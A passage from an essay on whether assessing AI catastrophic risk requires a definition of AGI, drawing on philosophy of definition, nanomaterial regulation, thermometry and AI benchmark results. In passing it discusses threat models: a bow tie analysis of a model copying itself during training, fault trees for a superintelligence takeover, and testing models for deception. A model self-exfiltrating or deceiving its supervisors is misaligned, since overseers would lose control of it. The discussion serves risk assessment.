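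Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' argument is more persuasive about research goals, its actual subject, than as a reason not to assess risk. They do not regard every contested concept as defective. Privacy and fairness are contested too, and researchers still study violations of both. They also decline to define AGI, offering a table of other people's definitions instead, yet they still assess it as a goal. An earlier paper, *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), warned that AGI sceptics may treat their target as more uniform than it is. The demand for clarity therefore applies equally to someone who says that AGI poses no danger.

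### Can people know about a kind before defining it?

The British philosopher Peter Geach rejected the Socratic principle in a 1966 commentary on the *Euthyphro*. He attributed to Socrates the assumptions that people who know they are using a term correctly must be able to give a general criterion for it, and that examples do not help anyone find out what the term means. Geach called this pattern the Socratic fallacy. He replied that people know many things they express in words they cannot define, and that a set of examples sometimes explains a word better than a definition does.

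The history of smallpox supports Geach. During Boston's epidemic of 1721, doctors deliberately infected some people with material from smallpox sores to give them a milder case. About 2 percent of these people died, compared with about 14 percent of those who caught the disease naturally. The comparison was imperfect, because the two groups may have differed in age and health, but it was still an assessment of risk. Nobody involved could have defined smallpox in the way Socrates wanted, since scientists did not discover viruses until the 1890s.

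Doctors in Boston, however, had thousands of cases to learn from and broadly agreed on which people had smallpox. Geach's reply applies to cyberweapons, since analysts can reason from Stuxnet and similar attacks, but it applies less well to AGI, which has no example that every camp accepts. Analysts can still use examples of narrower abilities, such as breaking into a computer or deceiving a person. They can also imagine an extreme case, such as a machine that could run every laboratory, company and army without human help. That machine would satisfy most definitions based on ability, so people can discuss its dangers without agreeing on where AGI begins. But their conclusions might not apply to a much weaker machine that also met someone's definition.

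Scholars still dispute whether Socrates committed the fallacy. Green examines passages from eight dialogues in *The "Socratic Fallacy" and the Priority of Controversy* and attributes to Socrates a rule of method, not a theory of knowledge. *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* (1998) offers a defence more useful for risk assessment. It accepts that Plato gave definition priority but argues that this was harmless because he distinguished knowledge from opinion. In the *Meno*, a traveller with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa gets there as surely as one who knows the way. Risk assessors work with probabilities, which are a kind of opinion in Plato's sense. Even if they cannot *know* anything about AGI before defining it, they may have well-founded beliefs about it.

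Plato also said that opinions tend not to last unless reasons support them. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed held opinions of this kind, since their forecasts moved by 69 years when it changed the question. The distinction between knowledge and opinion therefore allows for estimates but does not make them reliable.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam explained in 1975 how a word can refer to a kind of thing before anyone knows its nature. People who pointed at samples of gold and called them "gold" meant, roughly, whatever has the same nature as these. If Archimedes had mistaken another metal for gold, it still would not have been gold, even though nobody at the time could have run the test to prove it. Likewise, water was H₂O long before chemists discovered this. Even now, most speakers don't need to know the test, because they can defer to experts who do.

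This account requires samples with a common nature. People preparing for an unknown pathogen have no sample of it, so they pick it out by description, as whatever causes the next pandemic. A description can work well, but it can also refer to nothing. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier located Neptune as the unseen body disturbing the orbit of Uranus. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. If people pick out AGI as the first AI that can do some list of things, the description alone determines what counts as AGI, so they have in effect defined it.

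Someone applying Putnam's account to AGI could use human beings as the sample. "General intelligence" would then mean whatever lets people cope with so many problems. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that psychologists, neuroscientists and cognitive scientists have studied human intelligence for generations without agreeing on what it is. It may be a bundle of abilities with no common nature. Even if it has one, an AI with entirely different internal workings could be just as dangerous. People call something a weapon because of what it can do, not because of an underlying structure like the atoms that make something gold. Putnam's reply therefore helps much more with pathogens than with capabilities.

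The philosopher Friedrich Waismann attacked the demand for complete definitions in 1945. Suppose a substance looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but gives off a new kind of radiation. Existing usage does not determine whether it is gold. A chemist could add a rule about radiation, but some other surprise could then arise. Waismann called this permanent possibility of new doubtful cases *open texture*, which no set of rules can remove. He distinguished it from the vagueness of a word like "heap", where people already hesitate over ordinary cases and a more precise rule would settle them.

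Waismann's point applies to future capabilities at least as well as to gold, since future systems are likely to produce surprises. A definition of AGI therefore need not settle every possible case before assessment begins. If it had to, nobody could assess the toxicity of gold either. But chemists agree on nearly all the gold they meet, while people who discuss AGI disagree about systems they already use. Open texture justifies accepting doubtful cases at the edge of a concept, but it does not justify the lack of agreement about what is central to AGI.

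### How much each technique needs

Risk assessment techniques vary widely in how much information they require at the start. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques that AI developers could borrow from other industries. They noted that AGI has no universally accepted definition and used a loose one, but they could still explain how to use the techniques.

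Fault trees need the most specification. An analyst starts with an unwanted event and works backwards through combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft loses its brakes if a valve jams or if both of its pumps fail. If the valve jams on one flight in a million and each pump fails independently on one flight in 1,000, the probability of losing the brakes is about:

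0.000001 + (0.001 × 0.001) = 0.000002

The result is two in a million flights. To calculate it, the analyst had to know the system's parts, how they connect, how often each fails, and whether the failures are independent. If both pumps share a power supply, the multiplication is wrong. Koessler and Schuett left fault trees out of their selection because an AI catastrophe could arise from interacting political, economic and technical factors, which a fault tree reduces to yes-or-no events in simple chains. Other researchers had already drawn fault trees for a takeover by a superintelligence. These diagrams can organise an argument, but nobody has measured failure rates to put in them.

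An analyst draws a bow tie diagram around one unwanted event. Koessler and Schuett use the example of a model that copies itself during training. The analyst lists causes on the left, such as access to extra hardware or a person whom the model has persuaded to help, and consequences on the right, such as copies that nobody can find. Safeguards go between the event and each side, including isolation from the internet before the event and a search for copies afterwards. The analyst can complete the diagram without deciding whether the model is AGI. But the diagram gives no probability, and it leaves out interactions between causes.

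Scenario analysis does not need an exact account of what an AI will be able to do. A group chooses an issue and a few forces that could shape it, combines them into possible futures, and looks for the risks in each. For example, combining fast or slow technical progress with strict or weak regulation gives four futures. There is little evidence that futures imagined this way come about, so the method is better for preparing than for predicting.

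The Delphi method, which MIT's study of 24 risks used, requires no shared account of the mechanism, because each expert can use their own, but it does require a precisely worded question. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of the method's long-term accuracy. In that study, experts correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 developments in the American mental health profession would occur over 30 years. Random guessing would have got about nine right. That is encouraging, but anyone can tell afterwards whether most such developments have occurred, which is not true of AGI.

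| Technique | What the analyst must specify first | What can stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Parts, connections, failure rates | What happens after the unwanted event |
| Bow tie | One unwanted event and its safeguards | Probabilities, and the name of the category |
| Scenario analysis | An issue, a period and a few driving forces | Exact abilities and probabilities |
| Delphi | A question that someone can later resolve | How the event would come about |

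None of these techniques requires a definition of AGI unless the analyst uses the term in the event being analysed or the question put to experts. But the techniques that need less information also produce less. Only a fault tree derives a probability from measurements of individual parts. Delphi is the only one that relies on experts to estimate a probability without such measurements.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, works through an alternative to assessing AGI as a whole, dividing a possible catastrophe into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear abilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the ability as a hazard because it can serve medical research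 as well as an attack. This approach reduces the problem of definition but does not remove it, because someone still has to decide how much help with a biological weapon a model must give before it counts as having the ability. AI developers face this decision when they set capability thresholds.

### Nanomaterials: a regulatory test of the question

European regulators faced this choice with nanomaterials, which contain particles measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Some substances behave differently when their particles are this small, partly because a given mass has far more surface area. Toxicologists had begun to find specific hazards before any general European definition existed. In 2008, one group reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused asbestos-like inflammation, while short or tangled ones did not.

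In July 2011, Andrew Maynard, who directed the University of Michigan's Risk Science Center, published an article in *Nature* called "Don't define nanomaterials". He had earlier supported a regulatory definition but changed his mind. He argued that particles do not suddenly become dangerous at a particular size, and that the harm they do also depends on features such as shape and surface chemistry. A single size limit would therefore include harmless materials and exclude harmful ones. He wanted regulators to list the attributes that matter and set trigger values for action that they could revise as evidence came in.

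Hermann Stamm of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre replied in the same journal the following month, in "Nanomaterials should be defined". He argued that regulators and companies need to know which materials a rule applies to. A definition for that purpose can identify materials that deserve attention without classifying them as dangerous.

The Commission adopted Stamm's approach in October 2011. It recommended that a material should count as a nanomaterial if at least 50 percent of its particles, by number, measured between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. The Commission stated that the definition was based only on size, without regard to hazard or risk. The 50 percent threshold was also a choice, since an earlier draft had used 1 percent and the Commission's scientific advisers had suggested 0.15 percent. Legislators could lower the threshold to as little as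 1 percent where there were concerns about health, safety, the environment or competitiveness.

Counting particles gives a very different result from weighing them. Imagine a powder with equal numbers of spheres 50 and 1,000 nanometres wide. Each large sphere is 20 times as wide as a small one, so it has 20³ = 8,000 times the volume. The powder meets the definition, although the small spheres make up only about one part in 8,000 of its mass. If only 49 percent of the spheres were small, the powder would no longer qualify, even though its effect on a lung would hardly change, which is the problem Maynard had warned about.

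The Commission also had to deal with awkward cases, as Waismann would have expected. A sheet of graphene is thinner than one nanometre and can be much wider than 100, so the size range alone could exclude it. In 2011 the Commission listed graphene flakes, single-walled carbon nanotubes and fullerenes (cages of carbon atoms) as exceptions that counted as nanomaterials. In June 2022 it replaced the list with general rules for thin rods and plates. It kept the range of 1 to 100 nanometres and the 50 percent threshold, removed the option of a lower percentage, and limited the definition to solid particles.

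Later events supported both men on different points. Stamm was right that legal duties need a boundary. By February 2012, only seven registrations under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, had used a voluntary field to identify their substance as a nanomaterial. Since 2020, REACH has required companies to provide specific information about the nanoforms of the substances they register, which it identifies using the 2011 definition. The information includes particle size, shape, surface treatment and surface area, much the kind of attributes Maynard wanted regulators to consider. The definition determines who must report, and assessors then look at the features that could cause harm.

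Maynard was right that a material outside the definition of "nanomaterial" can still need an assessment. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority found that fewer than half the particles in titanium dioxide, then a common white food colouring, measured under 100 nanometres, so it fell short of the definition's 50 percent threshold. The authority considered the small particles anyway, could not rule out damage to DNA, and no longer regarded the additive as safe. The EU banned it from food in 2022. A joint committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency reached a more favourable conclusion in 2023. The two bodies disagreed about the biological evidence, and a better definition would not have resolved that.

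The comparison between nanomaterials and AGI is limited because definitions of AGI share no common scale. Regulators could choose an arbitrary boundary for nanomaterials because everyone accepted length as the scale, even where small particles were difficult to measure.

### Agreement on risks without agreement on AGI

In September 2025, about 80 people from government, national security, universities, industry and civil society met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks*, which the Federation of American Scientists published in January 2026, describes their conclusions. They treated the concept of AGI as contested and disagreed about when it might arrive, but they broadly agreed that more capable, general and autonomous AI could pose serious risks to the economy, national security and global stability. They thought these risks would grow as AI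 gained abilities and would not depend on one milestone.

Speakers described AGI in at least three ways. One described it as an almost unlimited supply of programmers, another as "deception machines" that would leave governments and armies unsure what was true, and a third as a system that could greatly speed up AI research. These descriptions point to different dangers, and a plan for one might do little about the others. Participants could still agree on what they called "no-regrets" actions, which would be useful in all three cases, such as war games, independent testing and a way for companies to report incidents.

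This is good evidence that people can start preparing before they agree on a definition, but weaker evidence that they agree about risk, because "could pose serious risks" is compatible with a probability of 1 percent or 50 percent. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action on the dangers of advanced AI, was a partner in the event and funded it, so the guests were not a neutral sample. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's participants accepted one definition of catastrophe and stated their probabilities, but their estimates remained far apart.

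The participants complained that confusion over AGI made it harder for policymakers to assess risks and design responses, and they did not conclude that definitions were unnecessary. The Federation of American Scientists' policy options included a set of operational definitions based on capabilities, such as automating a large part of research and development or working autonomously for long periods. Some thinkers, following the physicist Percy Bridgman, would say that a suitable test is enough to define such a capability.

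### Which tasks need a definition

A shared definition is needed mainly when different people must treat the same case in the same way. Forecasters need one if someone is going to average their probabilities, and statisticians need one to count cyberattacks across countries. A company needs one to know whether it must register a material or report an AI model, and a court needs one to penalize a company that fails to do so. Everyone who uses the definition must reach the same answer, at least for the cases they are likely to meet, but the definition does not have to explain the nature of the thing, as Socrates wanted.

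Much of a risk assessment can proceed without an agreed definition of the hazard. Toxicologists can test a particular particle, and evaluators can test whether a particular model helps a novice make a poison. Analysts can trace the steps from a capability to a disaster and look for places to interrupt them. Assessors must say exactly what they tested and under what conditions, but they can use different words for the whole category without contradicting each other.

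Some precautions can be taken without deciding whether any existing system is AGI. A hospital can add emergency capacity, for example, and an AI company can protect its models from theft. But if governments want to ban AGI by treaty, they will need to agree on a definition before inspections begin, because inspectors from rival countries will have to reach the same verdict on the same system.

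## Is it enough to define a capability by the test that detects it?

A ban on AGI would be much easier to enforce if a test could replace the definition. Every country could run the same test, and a system that passed would count as AGI whatever else people thought about it. A company could do the same for a narrower ability. It might skip defining hacking and decide that a model "can hack" if it breaks into at least eight of ten practice computers.

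A physicist whose measuring instruments had stopped working came up with operationalism, the view that a concept means no more than the operations people use to measure it. This view would justify both shortcuts.

### Bridgman's pressure gauges

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. Every existing pressure gauge broke down, so he could not tell how much pressure he had produced, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Bridgman had to invent a new gauge, and then others as he kept breaking his own record. He began to doubt that a word like "pressure" has a meaning where nobody can measure it.

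Bridgman found a second reason for doubt in Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity. Isaac Newton had declined to define time because everyone already knew what it was. Einstein noticed that being able to judge whether two events in one place happen together isn't enough to judge whether events far apart do. His procedure for distant events was to send a beam of light from each one to the midpoint between them, and to call the events simultaneous if the beams arrived together. Physicists had talked about distant simultaneity for generations without saying how to check it. Bridgman thought they would never have needed Einstein's revolution if they had paid attention to their operations.

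In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman applied this lesson to length. A person can measure a table with a ruler, but nobody can lay rulers to the moon, so astronomers time a beam of light there and back. That method fails for a star 105 light years away because the beam would take 210 years to return, so astronomers rely on longer chains of inference. Bridgman argued that, strictly speaking, two sets of operations make two concepts, and each should have its own name. He let physicists keep a single name if both procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be used, but he considered this a convenience, not proof that they measured the same thing.

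He also warned that because numbers go on forever, people are tempted to assume that the quantity they measure does too. AI evaluators face the same temptation. They can use a hacking test designed for students to score a system that runs 1,000 copies of itself at once, but the score may not mean what it meant for the students.

### Can a test be wrong?

The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". Donald Gillies, a philosopher of science, later pointed out that if a measuring procedure defines a concept, the procedure is automatically valid, and there is no point in asking whether it measures the right thing. Suppose a critic discovers that all ten of the company's practice computers had the same outdated password system. If "can hack" simply means passing the test, the critic has found no fault in it. The manager of a power station would disagree,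 because the test may not show whether the station's own computers could be hacked.

The psychologist Christopher Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, recounts an objection that L. J. Russell made the year after Bridgman's book appeared. If a ruler and a surveyor's triangulation measure two different concepts, their agreement means no more than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler across their chest both reading 37, and a disagreement would be no cause for concern. Green adds that Bridgman himself called some operations better than others. An electronic watch can be better than a spring-driven one only if there is such a thing as the time, which either watch can show incorrectly.

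The philosopher of science Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that defining concepts by their tests would multiply them without end. Each kind of thermometer would have its own temperature, and physicists could no longer state simple laws covering them all. Similarly, AI evaluators would define a new capability whenever they changed a model's instructions or tools. Hempel also observed that scientists often revise their original tests as they discover new laws, which they could not do if the tests fixed the meaning of their terms. He wanted scientific terms to stay partly open in meaning, much like Waismann's open texture, because otherwise there would be nothing left to discover about the things they name.

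In 1938 Bridgman conceded that his equation of meaning with operations was "obviously going too far" when taken out of context, and in 1953 he complained that he had "created a Frankenstein". But his 1927 book already contained a better idea. Physicists can reach some concepts only through the procedure that defines them, and others through several physically different procedures. Bridgman took being reachable in several ways as a sign that a concept stands for something real, and gave stress inside a solid body as an example.

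Comparing results across different kinds of tests is a useful check on claims about AI. If a model seems deceptive on only one questionnaire, the questionnaire may be the cause. If it also misleads opponents in negotiation games and supervisors in its progress reports, the deception is probably a feature of the model.

### From definition to validity

Psychologists adopted operationalism more eagerly than physicists did, and they worked out how to moderate it. Edward Tolman, who studied rats at Berkeley, measured their hunger by the time since they had last eaten. He also proposed counting how often a hungry rat would cross an electrified grid to reach food. Green objects that this count depends on the rat's tolerance of shocks as well as its hunger. That objection makes sense only if hunger is more than the count.

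Uljana Feest, a philosopher who has studied this period, argues that psychologists like Tolman meant such definitions to be partial and provisional. They were stating which observations they would accept as signs of hunger so that they could get on with their experiments. Someone who later found that bolder rats crossed more often could revise the definition and still be studying hunger.

In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" set out a method for checking whether a test measures the attribute its users say it does. The researcher first predicts how the attribute should relate to other things, then checks whether the scores fit those predictions. For example, a good test of anxiety should give patients higher scores on the morning of an operation than a month later, agree with other measures of anxiety, and not merely pick out slow readers. If a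 prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory of anxiety or the experiment, so researchers gain confidence gradually, over many results.

The company with ten practice computers could use the same method. If its test measures hacking ability, a model with a high score should also be able to break into computers it has never seen, and security staff should find more flaws with its help than with a weaker model's. The model's score should not drop sharply when an evaluator rewords the instructions.

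This method meets Gillies's objection, because a test can now be wrong, and Hempel's, because several tests can measure one concept. But it requires at least a rough theory of the ability and some independent evidence about it. Assessors have the least theory and evidence when they fear an ability that no system has yet shown.

### Carnap's criteria for a replacement

In 1950, the logical positivist Rudolf Carnap set out four requirements for *explication*, his term for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases. It should have exact rules of use. It should be fruitful, which for a scientific concept means that people can use it to state many general laws. And it should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

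Carnap's example was the word "fish", which everyday speakers once used for almost any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower class, and departing from everyday usage was worth it because the animals in the new class have far more in common.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication can change the subject. Someone who asks whether AGI will be dangerous, and is told only that systems scoring over 80 on a certain exam are safe, may not have been given an answer. The objection holds whenever the exact concept leaves out what people were worried about. A risk assessor should therefore judge a new concept's fruitfulness by whether it helps to predict or prevent harm. The $100 billion profit threshold for AGI fails by that standard, although it is exact and simple. The EU's size limit for nanomaterials is somewhat useful because it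 directs regulators to materials worth examining.

### Thermometers before a theory of heat

Thermometers were becoming reliable when there was still no accepted theory of heat. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Chang explains why this is puzzling. A thermometer maker assumes that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, but checking this seems to require a thermometer that already works.

People first judged temperature by how hot or cold things felt. They trusted the first instruments, which had no numbers, because the liquid rose and fell roughly as their sensations did. Then they used the instruments to correct those sensations. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same bowl of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The instrument gives one reading, and people came to trust that reading over what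 their hands felt.

Experimenters needed fixed points to put numbers on the scale. They tried melting butter and the heat of human blood before settling on freezing and boiling water. Later, with better thermometers, they found that the boiling point varies with air pressure and even with the vessel. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers disagreed at high temperatures if their makers had used different kinds of glass, while air thermometers agreed closely, so he preferred air. Physicists at the time were still arguing about whether heat was a fluid or a form of motion. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*, in which each generation uses an imperfect standard to build a better one, then uses the better one to correct the first.

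The work of the potter Josiah Wedgwood shows how defining a quantity by its test can go wrong. In the 18th century he wanted to measure the heat of his kilns, which were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass. He noticed that clay shrinks at high temperatures, and assumed that beyond red heat it shrank in proportion to the temperature. No trusted thermometer worked in that range, so he could not check this assumption. On a strict reading of operationalism, Wedgwood had defined a new quantity and could not be mistaken about it.

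Wedgwood's customers wanted to know what his numbers meant in ordinary degrees. He linked the two scales through the expansion of silver, which he could measure at the top of the mercury range and the bottom of his own, and calculated that his air furnace reached 21,877°F. The chemist John Daniell later showed that this conversion could not be right. It put the melting point of silver at about four and a half times the temperature of red heat. Chemists who used silver crucibles knew, often from having melted one, that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, and the extra fuel they burned to get from red heat to melting was far too little to explain such a rise. The accepted melting point of silver today is 1,763°F, while Wedgwood's scale put it at roughly 4,700°F.

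Daniell used rough practical knowledge to correct the instrument before there was an agreed way to measure such heat. AI evaluators can correct their tests in the same way. If a test indicates that a model cannot write working software, but thousands of customers use the model to write it, the test is wrong.

The history of temperature therefore supports starting with crude tests and improving them. But temperature was an easier case than AI. It turned out to be a single quantity, writing about thermometers did not change how water behaved, and experimenters could heat the same bath hundreds of times.

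### When the event may happen only once

Nobody can check a test for the ability to cause a catastrophe against later outcomes, because the outcome that would confirm it is the catastrophe itself. An airline, by comparison, can check an aptitude test for pilots by seeing how well the trainees later fly. Several things can partly replace this kind of check.

Assessors can repeat the steps even if they cannot repeat the whole event. To black out a country, an attacker would have to find a flaw in the grid's software, write a program to exploit it, avoid detection and damage equipment. Assessors can run the first three steps thousands of times on copies of the software. They can also study near misses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979 by estimating how close each serious incident at a reactor came to damaging the core. Assessors can also check whether their tests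 of earlier, weaker models predicted what people then did with those models.

None of this shows how the steps combine. Defenders may notice the first blackout and prevent the second, or one mistake may disable every backup at once. An assessor can measure the abilities needed for a disaster far more reliably than the chance that they will lead to one.

Repetition also matters because an attacker may try more often than an evaluator. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no successes (0.999¹⁰⁰), while an attacker who makes 1,000 has about a 63 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

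The pattern of failures can be as informative as the score. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, in which a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2 percent within four. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Astra would have solved 99.98 percent within four (1 − 0.12⁴). The remaining failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks, and an evaluator would want to know what those tasks have in common.

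### A score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a way to test for AGI, which it defines as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built over more than a century by analysing which test results tend to rise and fall together. The paper groups these abilities into ten domains worth 10 percent each, and a system that scores 100 percent counts as AGI.

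| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding long documents, finding typos | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Reversing a short list | 2% | 4% |
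| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Finding the odd item in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reacting, comparing, copying text | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

This definition does well on several of Carnap's criteria. It is close to what many people mean by AGI and far more exact than most rivals. It also showed that GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a difference that a single exam would have hidden. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but not a fixed set of questions, so assessors can use the best material available at the time. That makes it harder for a model to pass by memorising answers, but two assessors may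 choose different material and give the same model different totals.

Critics have questioned the choices behind the score, including the use of an average, which lets strength in one domain hide a complete absence of another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different measure. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5 would score zero because one of its domain scores is zero. The choice of mean does not affect whether a system counts as AGI, since that requires full marks in every domain, but it does affect any claim that GPT-5 was 57 percent of the way to AGI.

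Test designers must also choose which abilities to include. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out, one standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and the AGI score leaves out six of them, including smell, touch and bodily movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory to measure generality but uses only five domains and gives half the total weight to sensing and moving. A chatbot with no body could score 100 percent on the first measure but at most 50 percent on the second. The theory of human intelligence cannot determine which measure is right, because psychologists did not develop it to decide when a machine is general.

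*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly notes that the theory originated independently, but that Hendrycks and colleagues chose how to adapt and weight its tests for AI. It also finds the definition unclear about whether a system qualifies if it does each task only when prompted. An AI that answers any question but never starts anything itself poses different dangers from one that pursues its own projects.

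A test validated on people may also lack construct validity for machines. Psychologists know what a memory test implies about a person because they have seen how results correlate across millions of people. Those correlations need not hold for machines. A healthy adult who has mastered calculus can also remember yesterday, but the same may not be true of a model that can do calculus. The test may therefore predict much less about a model than about a person, so researchers have to establish its validity for machines separately.

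Hendrycks and colleagues openly chose to measure general cognitive abilities and leave out specialised know-how, and they caution that the score does not directly predict automation. For an assessor of catastrophic risk, this is the most serious limitation, because specialised know-how is what a terrorist would want from a model. The researchers also try to test underlying abilities, so that a system cannot make up for a missing ability with some other strength. But a model that compensates in this way could be just as useful to an attacker. For example, a model that cannot form memories may still complete a two-week intrusion by keeping notes in a file. Two systems could both score 57 percent even though only one of them could help someone make a pathogen.

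### Two tests of one model

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two new models on 9 November 2026. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* can be used to compare two tests that might each stand in for general ability. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created both tests. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many academic fields, most with short answers that a computer can check. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good.

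| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |

If a treaty defined AGI as a score of at least 70 percent, Fable 5.2 would be AGI on the first test and well short of it on the second. That is a serious problem for the treaty, but the two scores do not contradict each other, because they measure different things, as Russell's thermometer and ruler do. A harder set of freelance projects would have lowered the second score without any change in the model.

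The order of the models is better evidence that the tests disagree. GPT-6 Astra was 8.4 points behind Fable 5.1 on the exam but 2.9 points ahead on the freelance projects. Lee reports a similar split in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra led Fable by 166 to 164 on a general index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, but Fable led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. We can't say which model is more capable without specifying the work.

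The two tests also seem to show different rates of progress. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the exam score rose by about an eighth, while the freelance score more than doubled. But the failure rate fell by 25 percent on the exam (from 34.4% to 25.8%) and by 29 percent on the freelance projects (from 82.1% to 58.7%), which looks like a similar improvement. The tests don't determine whether successes or failures are the right thing to count. Physicists eventually had good reasons to treat one temperature scale as more than a convention, but AI evaluators don't yet have comparable reasons to prefer one scale.

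Tests that resemble whole jobs have been harder still. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. The business professor Ethan Mollick tried Fable 5.2 on a range of projects before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he called it "almost" AGI, if AGI means being as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He asked it to launch a business that would need only 20 minutes of his time a month. It researched 201 local governments and produced a plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students. He stopped before it took anyone's money, and judged that AI is probably not there yet if AGI means running a business independently.

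Even a single test can produce several results for one model. Bridgman worried that details such as whether a person with a metre stick boards a moving tram by running up from behind or by letting the tram pick them up might affect the measurement. For AI models, one such detail is how much computation the evaluator pays for. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on a coding test at the "high" setting and $44.70 at the maximum, but scored lower at the maximum than at a cheaper setting. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the most expensive run shows the most a model can do.

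Safeguards are another such detail. An earlier model, Fable 5, refused 9 percent of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that it ranked at or near the top of several tests if an older model answered the refused questions in its place, but fell significantly if testers counted refusals as failures. Anthropic likewise ran most of its tests of Fable 5.2 with safeguards that send many questions about biology and hacking to a weaker model. This procedure is right for a customer, who will use the model in this form, but wrong for an assessor who wants to know what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Anthropic's hacking results therefore come from Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards.

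Evaluators can respond by combining different kinds of evidence. METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It based this mainly on a model-training task and on what Anthropic disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Combining evidence in this way is closer to Cronbach and Meehl's approach than to Bridgman's.

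### Saturation and Goodhart's law

A test is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra's predecessor had scored 78.5 percent. A future model could be much better than Astra at this and get the same score.

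Saturation matters less when a test is meant to warn of an ability than when it is meant to rank models. A perfect score still shows that the model has the ability, provided it did not remember the answers. OpenAI worried that Astra might have read about old flaws during training, so it built a second version of the test from flaws that had emerged in the previous three months. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Memory cannot explain that result, so the second test greatly strengthened the case that the first had measured a real ability.

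A test can also lose its value because people act on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. He was writing about attempts to manage the economy through the money supply. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave *Goodhart's law* its popular form, that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

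Selecting a model by its test score can lead a developer to overestimate its ability, even without any dishonesty. Suppose that each model's score is its true ability plus luck, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. A developer who picks a model because it scored 10 points above average should expect its ability to be only 5 points above average, because half of its lead was probably luck. The overestimate grows if the developer keeps training the model until its score improves, since some adjustments will help only on the test.

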